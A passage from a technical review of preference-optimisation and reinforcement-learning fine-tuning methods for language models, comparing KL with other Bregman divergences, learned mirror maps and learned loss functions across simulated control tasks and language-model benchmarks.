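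Xu and colleagues see the extra restraint as protection against errors from small samples. Huang and colleagues treat it as a bias, and their guarantee for this algorithm needs a larger β and more rounds as the required accuracy increases. The two views are compatible because the restraint helps when the estimated targets are poor but wastes rounds when they are good. Which effect matters more depends on the number of samples per prompt.

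### Preferences that no reward can express

Some judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no fixed reward exists for the rounds to maximise. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, aim instead for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In each round, the reward of a response is its expected win rate against the current policy:

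r_t(x, y) = E[P(y preferred to y′ | x)], with y′ drawn from π_t.

Suppose the preferences in the cycle above are certain and the current policy gives A, B and C probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If a tie counts as half a win, their rewards are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.60. C has the highest reward because it beats A, the most common response. A KL step with β = 1 changes the probabilities to (0.523, 0.257, 0.220).

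The equilibrium here is the uniform policy (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), but the step moves away from it, and the KL divergence of the uniform policy from the current one rises from 0.070 to 0.075. The divergence rises at every round, whatever β is, because both policies have an expected reward of exactly ½ and the normalising constant exceeds e^(1/(2β)) unless all rewards are equal. The convergence bound does not apply because the reward changes with the policy. The known guarantee is for the average of the policies from all rounds. Rosset and colleagues credit Swamy and colleagues with proving it for exact steps of this kind, and prove convergence on average for their own method.

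Direct Nash Optimization fits the implicit reward to these win rates with a classification loss. In practice, GPT-4 judges the responses and supplies some of them, and training uses only pairs with a clear winner. Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way raised its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 from 7 to 33 per cent. The training data included answers from GPT-4, a stronger model, so the gain does not measure self-improvement alone.

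### Coverage collapse

If one KL round with a small β has the same optimum as many rounds with a large β, resetting the reference can only help by making that optimum easier to reach. Huang and colleagues argue that it does. They measure a policy by its response coverage, C, which is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of producing a best response. This is the expected number of samples until a best response appears, so lower is better.

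Their negative result concerns REINFORCE, which follows the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the model's parameters. For any accuracy ε up to 1/64, they construct a problem with one prompt in which the starting model has C ≤ 6, so a best response has probability at least one in six. Even with exact gradients and a separate score for every response, C rises to the order of exp(1/√ε) during training, up to constants in the exponent, and the number of steps needed grows at least in proportion to this value. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent the collapse, because the penalty must be weak for the policy to get within ε of the maximum reward.

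In an example with three responses, the probabilities are 0.167, 0.700 and 0.133 and the rewards are 1, 0.95 and 0, so the average reward is 0.83. The gradient changes each response's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average, so the score of the common second-best response rises more than that of the rarer best one. After normalisation, the log-probability of the best response falls at a rate of 0.020 even though the expected reward rises. Once the best response has become rare, its gradient is tiny, so it recovers very slowly.

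An exact mirror-descent step never lowers the probability of the response with the highest reward. The multiplier λ cannot exceed the highest reward, because then every probability would fall and they would no longer sum to one. The change in φ⁻¹ for the best response is therefore never negative. This holds for every potential, not only for KL.

Training only approximates the exact step, however, and errors accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that T rounds of KL steps with resets still reach a reward gap of at most β log(2C_0)/T, where C_0 is the coverage of the starting model, provided each new policy stays within a KL divergence of

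1/(64 C_0 T² log(eT))

from the exact step. With high probability over prompts, every policy along the way also produces a best response at least half as often as the starting model does. The conditions are demanding. For C_0 = 6 and ten rounds, the tolerance is about 8 × 10⁻⁶, and the theorem guarantees preserved coverage for only about 72 per cent of prompts.

They then show that several algorithms can meet the tolerance with complexity polynomial in C_0 and 1/ε. These include simplified versions of PPO, a version of REBEL that draws both responses from the current policy, and the mean-reward shortcut. Strong regularisation makes each round easy by keeping the target close to the reference, and the resets let many small improvements accumulate.

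The complete guarantees assume a model that trains only a linear layer on fixed features, with rewards linear in the same features. They also treat each response as a single unit rather than a long sequence of tokens. The theory favours solving each round fairly thoroughly, whereas Huang and colleagues observe that practitioners commonly take only one to four gradient steps before collecting new data.

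### When moving the reference does harm

These results assume that the reward is correct, which is roughly true when a program can check the answer. With a reward learned from comparisons, over-optimisation becomes a risk again, because resetting the reference policy removes the limit on how far the policy can drift from the data. For example, twenty exact KL rounds at β = 0.1 have the same target as one round at β = 0.005. Collecting new judgements in each round can correct some of the resulting errors, but reusing an old reward model or dataset cannot.

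One remedy is to add a second, weaker penalty for moving away from the original policy. *Mirror Descent Beyond Euclidean Stability* (2026) analyses such an anchor for mirror descent in general, where the term added to the objective is μ D_h(π, π_0). It proves that anchored runs from nearly identical starting points end close together, while the convergence guarantee worsens only by logarithmic factors. For the error to vanish, μ has to shrink as the number of steps grows.

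For a fixed reward and a 0-potential, one can work out where an anchored policy ends up. Each round now satisfies

(β + μ) φ⁻¹(π_new) = β φ⁻¹(π_old) + μ φ⁻¹(π_0) + r − λ.

The policy converges to the optimum of one round from π_0 at strength μ. This limit does not depend on β, which affects how fast the policy reaches it. Nash-MD, an earlier method for general preferences, uses the same idea with KL. Before each step, it averages the log-probabilities of the current and original policies. According to Rosset and colleagues, this makes the last policy converge, not just the average of the policies across steps.

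Few studies directly compare fixed and moving references. In *ADPO*, Wang (2025) tested both with small networks that chose among four candidates from noisy preferences. Resetting the reference every five epochs improved results by 5 to 11 per cent in three of four online settings. When the networks learned from a fixed teacher instead, the better choice depended on the task. Wang also reports gains of 12 to 93 per cent over "standard DPO", but that baseline has no reference policy, so the gains show the value of having a reference, not an advantage over DPO as Rafailov and colleagues defined it.

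### Steps in logits and steps with other distances

Anchored DPO, the method in Wang's paper, divides the log-ratios between policy and reference by a temperature τ and applies a softmax to get an anchored distribution p. It then minimises KL(q, p), where q is a target distribution. At the optimum, the policy is proportional to π_ref q^τ. If q is proportional to exp(r/c), a completed round with the reference set to the current policy is therefore an exact KL step of strength c/τ.

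Wang also claims that each gradient update within a round is itself a mirror-descent step. Wang defines the update through a minimisation over logits and states that it multiplies p by exp(−η(p − q)). Setting the derivative to zero instead gives the weighted average (1 − η)p + ηq. With p = (0.9, 0.1), q = (0.5, 0.5) and η = 1, the average equals q after one step, whereas the multiplicative rule gives (0.80, 0.20). The multiplicative rule is ordinary gradient descent on the logits. The claimed equivalence therefore holds for completed rounds but not for single updates.

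All the repeated preference methods above use KL to measure the distance between successive policies, though the mean-reward shortcut also adds a chi-squared term. Neither the additivity argument nor the convergence bound requires KL, and Huang and colleagues suggest that other divergences may play a similar role.

Working on control tasks, Xiong and colleagues repeat mirror-descent steps with both squared distance and KL. They prove fast convergence for both, including the error from approximating each step with a network, which they measure with a Bregman divergence in the dual space that matches the mirror map. With squared distance, the network's outputs are not probabilities, so every update needs a projection over all actions. KL on the probability simplex needs no projection because the softmax normalises the outputs. For a language model, the squared-distance projection is feasible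 only with a token-level penalty.

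## Experiments that vary or learn the distance

The convergence bound for repeated steps holds for every mirror map, but it does not show which map produces the best policy in practice. Researchers have studied this by searching for good mirror maps automatically and by replacing KL with another distance in an existing method.

### Learned mirror maps in games and control tasks

Before their work on preference losses, Alfano and colleagues searched for mirror maps in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a simulator supplies the reward. They repeated mirror-descent steps, updating the reference along the way, and looked for the potential that led to the highest final reward.

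In Grid-World, where an agent moves around a small grid, they learned one map on randomly generated layouts and tested it on five layouts from earlier publications and 256 new random ones. The learned map performed best throughout, followed by squared distance and then KL, even though the training settings had been tuned for the two standard distances. The theory they tested suggests that larger errors in the estimated rewards should lead to worse policies, but the learned map had the largest errors and the best results. It also changed the policy least in the early steps and produced the fewest temporary drops in reward.

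They then ran a separate search on each of two classic control tasks and three simplified Atari games. The table gives average final scores over 100 runs, and higher is better.

| Task | KL | Map learned on the same task | Maps learned on the other four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −105.6 | −88.5 | −103.6 to −78.3 |
| CartPole | 359 | 500 | 457 to 491 |
| Asterix | 17.8 | 30.2 | 3.2 to 27.3 |
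| Freeway | 53.7 | 58.2 | 22.3 to 58.6 |
| SpaceInvaders | 82 | 170 | 100 to 144 |

A mirror map beat KL in 16 of the 20 transfers to a new task, but in two transfers to Asterix it scored at most a quarter of what KL did.

All the maps learned on these five tasks give the worst actions zero probability once the actions' scores differ modestly. Alfano and colleagues suspect that this saves samples that would otherwise go to bad actions. Because the maps assign zero probabilities, they do not come from 0-potentials, so Theorem 3.1 does not cover them and they could not be used in a preference loss without modification.

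### The search for preference losses

Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to preference data in *Learning Loss Landscapes in Preference Optimization*. This was the first version of *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, and some of the experiments differ between the two versions.

The main test uses the "ant", a four-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The ant can already run and has to learn to run without using one of its legs. Using that leg brings a heavy penalty, so the original agent scores only 1,700 on the new task. An agent trained directly on the new task, the target agent, scores 3,900.

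Each dataset contains 1,280 pairs of trajectories, which serve as the responses. In the base data, every pair compares a trajectory from the target agent with one from the original agent, and a simulated Bradley-Terry judge uses the true rewards to pick the winner. In the mixed-quality data, half of the pairs are of this kind, a quarter compare two trajectories from the target agent, and a quarter compare two from the original agent, so some of the chosen trajectories are poor. In the noisy data, a fixed share of the labels is wrong.

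The inverse potential φ⁻¹, the outer function g and the SFT function ψ are each a small neural network with one hidden layer of 126 units. The weights are non-negative and every unit applies an increasing function, such as a root, a power or a logarithm, so the whole network is increasing. Additional logarithmic terms allow the search to recover known losses exactly. A temporally aware loss has a second input, which is the first multiplied by the fraction of training completed. A limit on its weights keeps the function increasing at every stage of training.

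Tuning these networks by ordinary gradient descent would be difficult, because the quantity of interest is the reward after a full training run. With two pairs per update and 12 passes through the data, a run takes 7,680 updates, and differentiating through all of them would need a great deal of memory. Alfano and colleagues instead used evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient by trial. Let ζ be the parameters of the loss and F(ζ) the true reward of a policy trained with it. The method draws random directions ε, trains policies with the parameters moved a small distance s along each direction and against it, and computes the average of

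ε [F(ζ + sε) − F(ζ − sε)]/(2s).

Directions that improve the trained policy get a large weight in this average, and ζ then moves along the average. Each step used 256 perturbed losses and a search on the ant took 256 steps, which is about 65,000 training runs at one run per loss. The search also needs the true reward, which is available in the simulator but not for the quality of a chatbot's answers.

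### Which parts of the loss mattered

The table shows average scores of 25 trained agents. Most standard errors lie between 40 and 140, though a few are several hundred. The brackets show the share of wrong labels in the data used for the search.

| Loss | Base data | 10% wrong labels | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 | 3,082 | 2,530 | 1,519 |
| f-DPO, Jensen-Shannon | 3,621 | 3,192 | 2,494 | 1,633 |
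| CPO | 3,450 | 2,967 | 2,427 | 2,000 |
| ORPO | 3,087 | 2,841 | 2,359 | 1,953 |
| SimPO | 3,683 | 2,314 | 118 | −3,828 |
| SFT on chosen trajectories only | 3,287 | 2,733 | 2,345 | 2,049 |
| Two-step, g = log σ (10%) | 3,551 | 3,190 | 2,552 | 1,569 |
| Two-step, g learned (10%) | 3,701 | 3,490 | 2,886 | 2,074 |
| One-step, g = log σ (10%) | 3,789 | 3,813 | 3,280 | 3,279 |
| One-step, g learned (10%) | 3,861 | 3,724 | 2,845 | 1,771 |
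| One-step, g learned (30%) | 3,931 | 3,834 | 3,735 | 3,417 |

When 30 per cent of the labels are wrong, no existing preference method beats plain SFT, and DPO leaves the ant performing worse than it did before training. The best learned loss still scores 3,417 at that noise level, and on clean data it matches the target agent.

With g fixed to log σ, the search returned DPO in the two-step class and a variant of CPO in the one-step class, both of which use the logarithm. Alfano and colleagues conclude that KL is the best Bregman divergence for this outer function and that the significant gains come from learning g. Preliminary runs with f-divergences also favoured KL, although the table's results for DPO and the Jensen-Shannon version of f-DPO are too close to separate.

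The two-step results support this. With g fixed, the learned loss performs like DPO at every noise level. Learning g as well adds 150 to 500 points.

In the one-step class, however, most of the gain over CPO appeared before g was learned. With 10 per cent of labels wrong, the loss with g = log σ scores 3,813, compared with 2,967 for CPO, and learning g on the same data brings no further improvement. Results in the first version of the paper were much the same with g fixed throughout, at 3,837 against 2,675 for ORPO. If the distance is still KL and the outer function is still log σ, the gain can come from little besides the SFT term and the scale of the two terms. CPO, as Alfano and colleagues write it, gives both terms the same weight, whereas the search could change the balance. A CPO baseline with a tuned weight κ would show how much of the improvement comes from that change.

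Evolution strategies follow local improvements, so the return to the logarithm means that the search found nothing better along its path, but a better potential could exist elsewhere. The learned losses can also be highly specialised. A one-step loss with g = log σ, learned from the mixed-quality data, scores 3,206 on the base data but −3,967 when 30 per cent of labels are wrong.

Tuning affects these comparisons as well. In the first version, which used one set of training settings tuned for ORPO, ORPO largely outperformed DPO. In the later version, which tuned each method separately, DPO outperformed ORPO on the ant except at the highest noise level.

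A second robot, the one-legged Hopper, learned from scratch on 5,120 pairs from an expert that scores 2,100 and a weak agent that scores 900.

| Loss | Base data | Mixed quality | 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1,796 | 458 | 693 |
| IPO | 2,049 | 1,606 | 739 |
| CPO | 2,078 | 1,078 | 1,813 |
| ORPO | 2,022 | 1,039 | 1,710 |
| SimPO | 2,027 | 1,460 | 1,794 |

DPO and IPO have the same distance and differ only in g, yet on mixed-quality data their scores are more than 1,100 points apart. CPO and ORPO have the same g but different potentials, and their scores stay within about 100 points of each other. No search was involved here, and the pattern still agrees with the view that g matters more than the distance. (The paper's text singles out SimPO as the only method clearly better than the weak agent on mixed-quality data, but IPO scores higher in its own table.)

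### The shape of the learned outer functions

Alfano and colleagues give simplified formulas for two of the losses with a learned g. With u = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), the one from the mixed-quality data is

0.82 log π(y_w|x) + 1.7u + 0.33u² + 0.36u³.

The slope of the preference part is 1.7 + 0.66u + 1.08u², which is positive everywhere and rises from 1.7 at a margin of zero to 32 at a margin of 5. The slope of log σ, which DPO uses, falls from 0.5 to 0.007 over the same range. Once the chosen response is well ahead, DPO's slope is therefore close to zero, while this loss's slope keeps growing. BPO's outer functions behave similarly when λ is positive.

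Larger slopes give the preference term more weight relative to the SFT term. The preference term has about twice the weight of the SFT term at a margin of zero, and about 40 times the weight at a margin of 5. Larger slopes do not necessarily make the updates larger, because training clipped every gradient to a maximum length of 1.3.

The cubic loss also has no finite best margin. If a share P of judges prefers the first of two responses, the average slope is (2P − 1)(1.7 + 1.08u²) + 0.66u, which is positive at every positive margin u when P exceeds one half. Even a narrow majority therefore makes the margin grow without bound, and only the SFT term and the end of training limit it. This does no harm for a robot that should copy the better agent, but the loss would be a poor choice for a developer who wants the margin to reflect how divided the judges are.

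The loss for data with 30 per cent wrong labels is

0.82 log π(y_w|x) + max(1.39u², 0.12u).

As printed, the squared term also rewards large negative margins. An increasing function cannot do that, so the term presumably applies only when u is positive. If so, the loss has a strong effect on pairs that the policy already ranks as labelled and hardly any on the others. This makes sense when many labels are wrong, because a label that contradicts a fairly good policy's ranking is quite likely to be one of them.

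The first version of the paper describes another way to resist noise. On noisy Hopper data, with g fixed, the learned loss increased the push on the rejected response as the margin became more negative, but kept the push on the chosen response roughly constant. A wrong label therefore could not cause a large update towards a bad trajectory.

### From the simulator to language models

In the first version of the paper, Alfano and colleagues tested a learned potential directly on a language model. They took a public preference dataset and replaced a random half of the responses with answers from gemma-2b, a weaker model. They then fine-tuned gemma-7b on the modified dataset, once with ORPO and once with the loss learned on the ant's mixed-quality data. In that learned loss, g was still log σ.

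The learned loss ranked 62 per cent of test pairs correctly, compared with 57 per cent for ORPO. It won 53 per cent of head-to-head comparisons on AlpacaEval, which is less than two standard errors above 50 per cent if the test used the benchmark's usual 805 prompts. The learned loss also had a different SFT term from ORPO's, so these results don't show that the distance caused the improvement. The same loss scored 1,735 on Hopper's mixed-quality data. A search on that dataset had found a loss that scored only 1,099, so at least one of these searches stopped far from the best available loss.

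The losses with a learned g did poorly on language models, and a likely reason is the mismatch in scale. No margin in the simulator could exceed 6, but the log-probabilities of two whole texts can easily differ by 50. At a margin of 50, the cubic loss has a slope of about 2,700, compared with 0.82 for the SFT term. Almost the whole update would then come from the pair with the largest margin, and that margin is often large because one text is longer than the other.

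Alfano and colleagues therefore used what they had learned from the simulations to design a loss by hand. This loss, TA-MPO, is the temporally aware form with logarithms throughout. They had good reason from the simulations to change the loss during training. On Hopper's mixed-quality data, ORPO scored 975, a learned loss that stayed fixed scored 1,099, and one that could change scored 2,032. On the ant's base data, the corresponding scores were 3,277, 3,473 and 3,903. But on the ant's mixed-quality data, the changing loss scored lower than the fixed one, at 3,251 against 3,485.

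In tests on AlpacaEval with gemma-7b and mistral-7b, TA-MPO improved on existing methods. It keeps the logarithm, so its penalty is still KL and its gains are not evidence for using a different distance. The gains could come from the schedule, the SFT term or the fixed target γ.

DiscoPOP searched directly on language models, using a language model to write new outer functions as code and testing them on the final task. This avoids the mismatch in scale, but it too leaves DPO's log-ratio in place.

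### Bregman penalties in training on task rewards

Yuan and colleagues changed the distance in reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Their method, Group-Based Mirror Policy Optimization (GBMPO), samples eight responses to each problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. A Bregman penalty, summed over the tokens, keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

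Their baseline is Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO that no longer favours long wrong answers. They compared its KL penalty with half the squared distance and with neural mirror maps of 380 parameters, which were either random or found by evolution strategies. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, in every run, with three random seeds per method. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and MBPP and HumanEval consist of short programming tasks. The HumanEval scores come from the models trained on MBPP.

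| Penalty | GSM8K (%) | Tokens per answer | MBPP (%) | Tokens per answer | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.7 | 209 | 58.3 | 49 | 53.5 |
| KL (Dr. GRPO) | 81.2 | 271 | 59.8 | 76 | 62.1 |
| Squared distance | 86.7 | 311 | 60.2 | 58 | 62.1 |
| Random mirror map | 85.1 | 431 | 60.1 | 57 | 59.5 |
| Evolved mirror map | 85.5 | 442 | 60.8 | 49 | 60.7 |

The 5.5-point gain of squared distance on GSM8K is far larger than the variation between seeds and amounts to about 73 more correct answers on 1,319 test problems. The gains were similar with another base method, GSPO, which uses the probability ratios of whole responses. With GSPO, accuracy rose from 80.7 per cent with KL to between 83.6 and 85.6 per cent.

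The programming results are much weaker. MBPP has 500 test problems, so the best result is five problems above the baseline. The reported figures come from each method's best checkpoint, chosen on validation data. The evolved map scored 58.3 per cent at step 900, 60.8 at step 950 and 59.1 at step 1,000. At step 1,000, the three alternatives scored between 59.1 and 60.0 per cent, and Dr. GRPO scored 59.8. On HumanEval+, which has stricter tests than HumanEval, Dr. GRPO scored 57.0 per cent and the three alternatives scored between 53.5 and 55.3. Dr. GRPO also had the highest score on all four programming benchmarks when models had ten attempts at each problem.

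The evolutionary search consisted of 180 training runs, 12 in each of 15 rounds. Each run was kept short to save computing, at 200 steps for GSM8K and 100 for MBPP, compared with 4,000 and 1,000 in the final training. Twelve trials per round also give only a very rough estimate of a gradient in 380 dimensions. The search added 0.4 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on MBPP.

Yuan and colleagues see its main value in more consistent results, since the standard deviation on MBPP fell from 0.6 to 0.2. The variances therefore differ by a factor of nine. With three normally distributed results in each group, chance alone produces a ratio at least this large, in either direction, about a fifth of the time.

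### Shape or strength

The baseline's KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.01, while the Bregman penalties had one of 0.0001, so the comparison changes the penalty's strength as well as its shape.

The squared-distance runs had almost no penalty. For a move from even odds to (0.9, 0.1), the KL divergence is 0.37 and half the squared distance is 0.16. Multiplied by their coefficients, these give penalties of 0.0037 and 0.000016, so the KL penalty is about 230 times as large. Half the squared distance cannot exceed 1 at any position, so the total penalty for a 311-token answer is at most about 0.03, while a correct answer earns a reward of 1.

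The random mirror maps had even less. According to the appendix, the search drew its starting parameters from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. If the random maps in the main runs were drawn the same way, their logarithmic part amounts to a KL penalty with a strength of about 10⁻⁶, a ten-thousandth of the baseline's. In about half of the draws, this part would be negative and would reward distance from the reference. These maps still gained 3.9 points on GSM8K, and it is hard to see how their shape could have caused the gain.

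A weaker penalty could plausibly help by itself. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO without a KL penalty. It argues that the usual reason for the penalty, an unreliable learned reward, disappears when a program checks the answers. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation for the reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that other recent work takes the same view because it considers the penalty too conservative for long chains of reasoning. The Dr. GRPO baseline of Yuan and colleagues is therefore more restrained than the published method.

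*Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tested the strength of the KL penalty directly by training a model with GRPO at two settings of the KL coefficient. Lowering it from 0.04 to 0.001 raised three of four scores by 0.7 to 2.4 points and lowered the fourth by 0.6. At the higher setting, the model also went through a phase of about 200 steps in which it produced long, often nonsensical answers. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) cites a related finding that the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards, rather than the choice between forward and reverse KL, mainly determine how many of the good answers a trained model keeps.

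The answer lengths give mixed evidence on whether the weakly penalised models were freer to change. These models moved furthest from the original model's 209 tokens on GSM8K, but the model with the KL penalty moved furthest on MBPP.

In principle, even a very weak penalty can affect the result through its shape. When rewards are only 0 or 1, all policies that always answer correctly are equally good, so the penalty determines which of them is optimal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* explains that, with a KL penalty, the optimal policy approaches a single policy as β goes to zero. By the multiplicative update, this is the reference policy restricted to correct answers. Suppose the reference gives the two correct responses probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01. A vanishing KL penalty on whole responses leads to (0.90, 0.10), and a vanishing squared distance to (0.54, 0.46). However, these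 are exact optima, and a few thousand small updates are unlikely to bring a model close enough to them for such a weak penalty to determine the result.

The way the penalty enters the loss also matters. An early token affects which later positions the model reaches, and so how far it will deviate from the reference there. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that penalising each token separately misses this effect. With such a penalty, the loss does not have the optimum that the theory assigns to the summed divergence, whether the penalty uses KL or another distance.

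Yuan and colleagues did not include a run without a penalty, or one with a KL penalty at a coefficient of 0.0001. Either would help to separate the effect of the divergence's shape from that of the penalty's strength. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) had already studied the choice of divergence as a way to prevent a loss of diversity in training on checkable answers, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as previously unexplored in group-based training.

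### Why the two studies disagree about KL

Alfano and colleagues' search arrived at KL, while Yuan and colleagues conclude that KL is not the best choice. The two results concern different uses of the distance. In a preference loss, the inverse potential defines the implicit reward, so a poor choice of potential distorts the entire training signal. In GBMPO, a program computes the reward, and the distance only adds a small correction.

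The two comparisons also differ in how they set strength. The search on the ant could change both the scale and the shape of the logarithm, so it compared potentials at strengths that suited them. GBMPO compared one setting of each penalty, with coefficients that differed by a factor of 100.

The size of the probabilities also matters. Whole texts have probabilities too small for most alternatives to the logarithm, but next-token probabilities are often large enough for squared distance to differ usefully from KL. The control tasks resemble the next-token case because they offer only a handful of actions at each step, and learned maps beat KL there even under training settings tuned for KL. This is better evidence for another distance than the GSM8K result, but it comes from small networks, not from a language model that chooses among many thousands of tokens.
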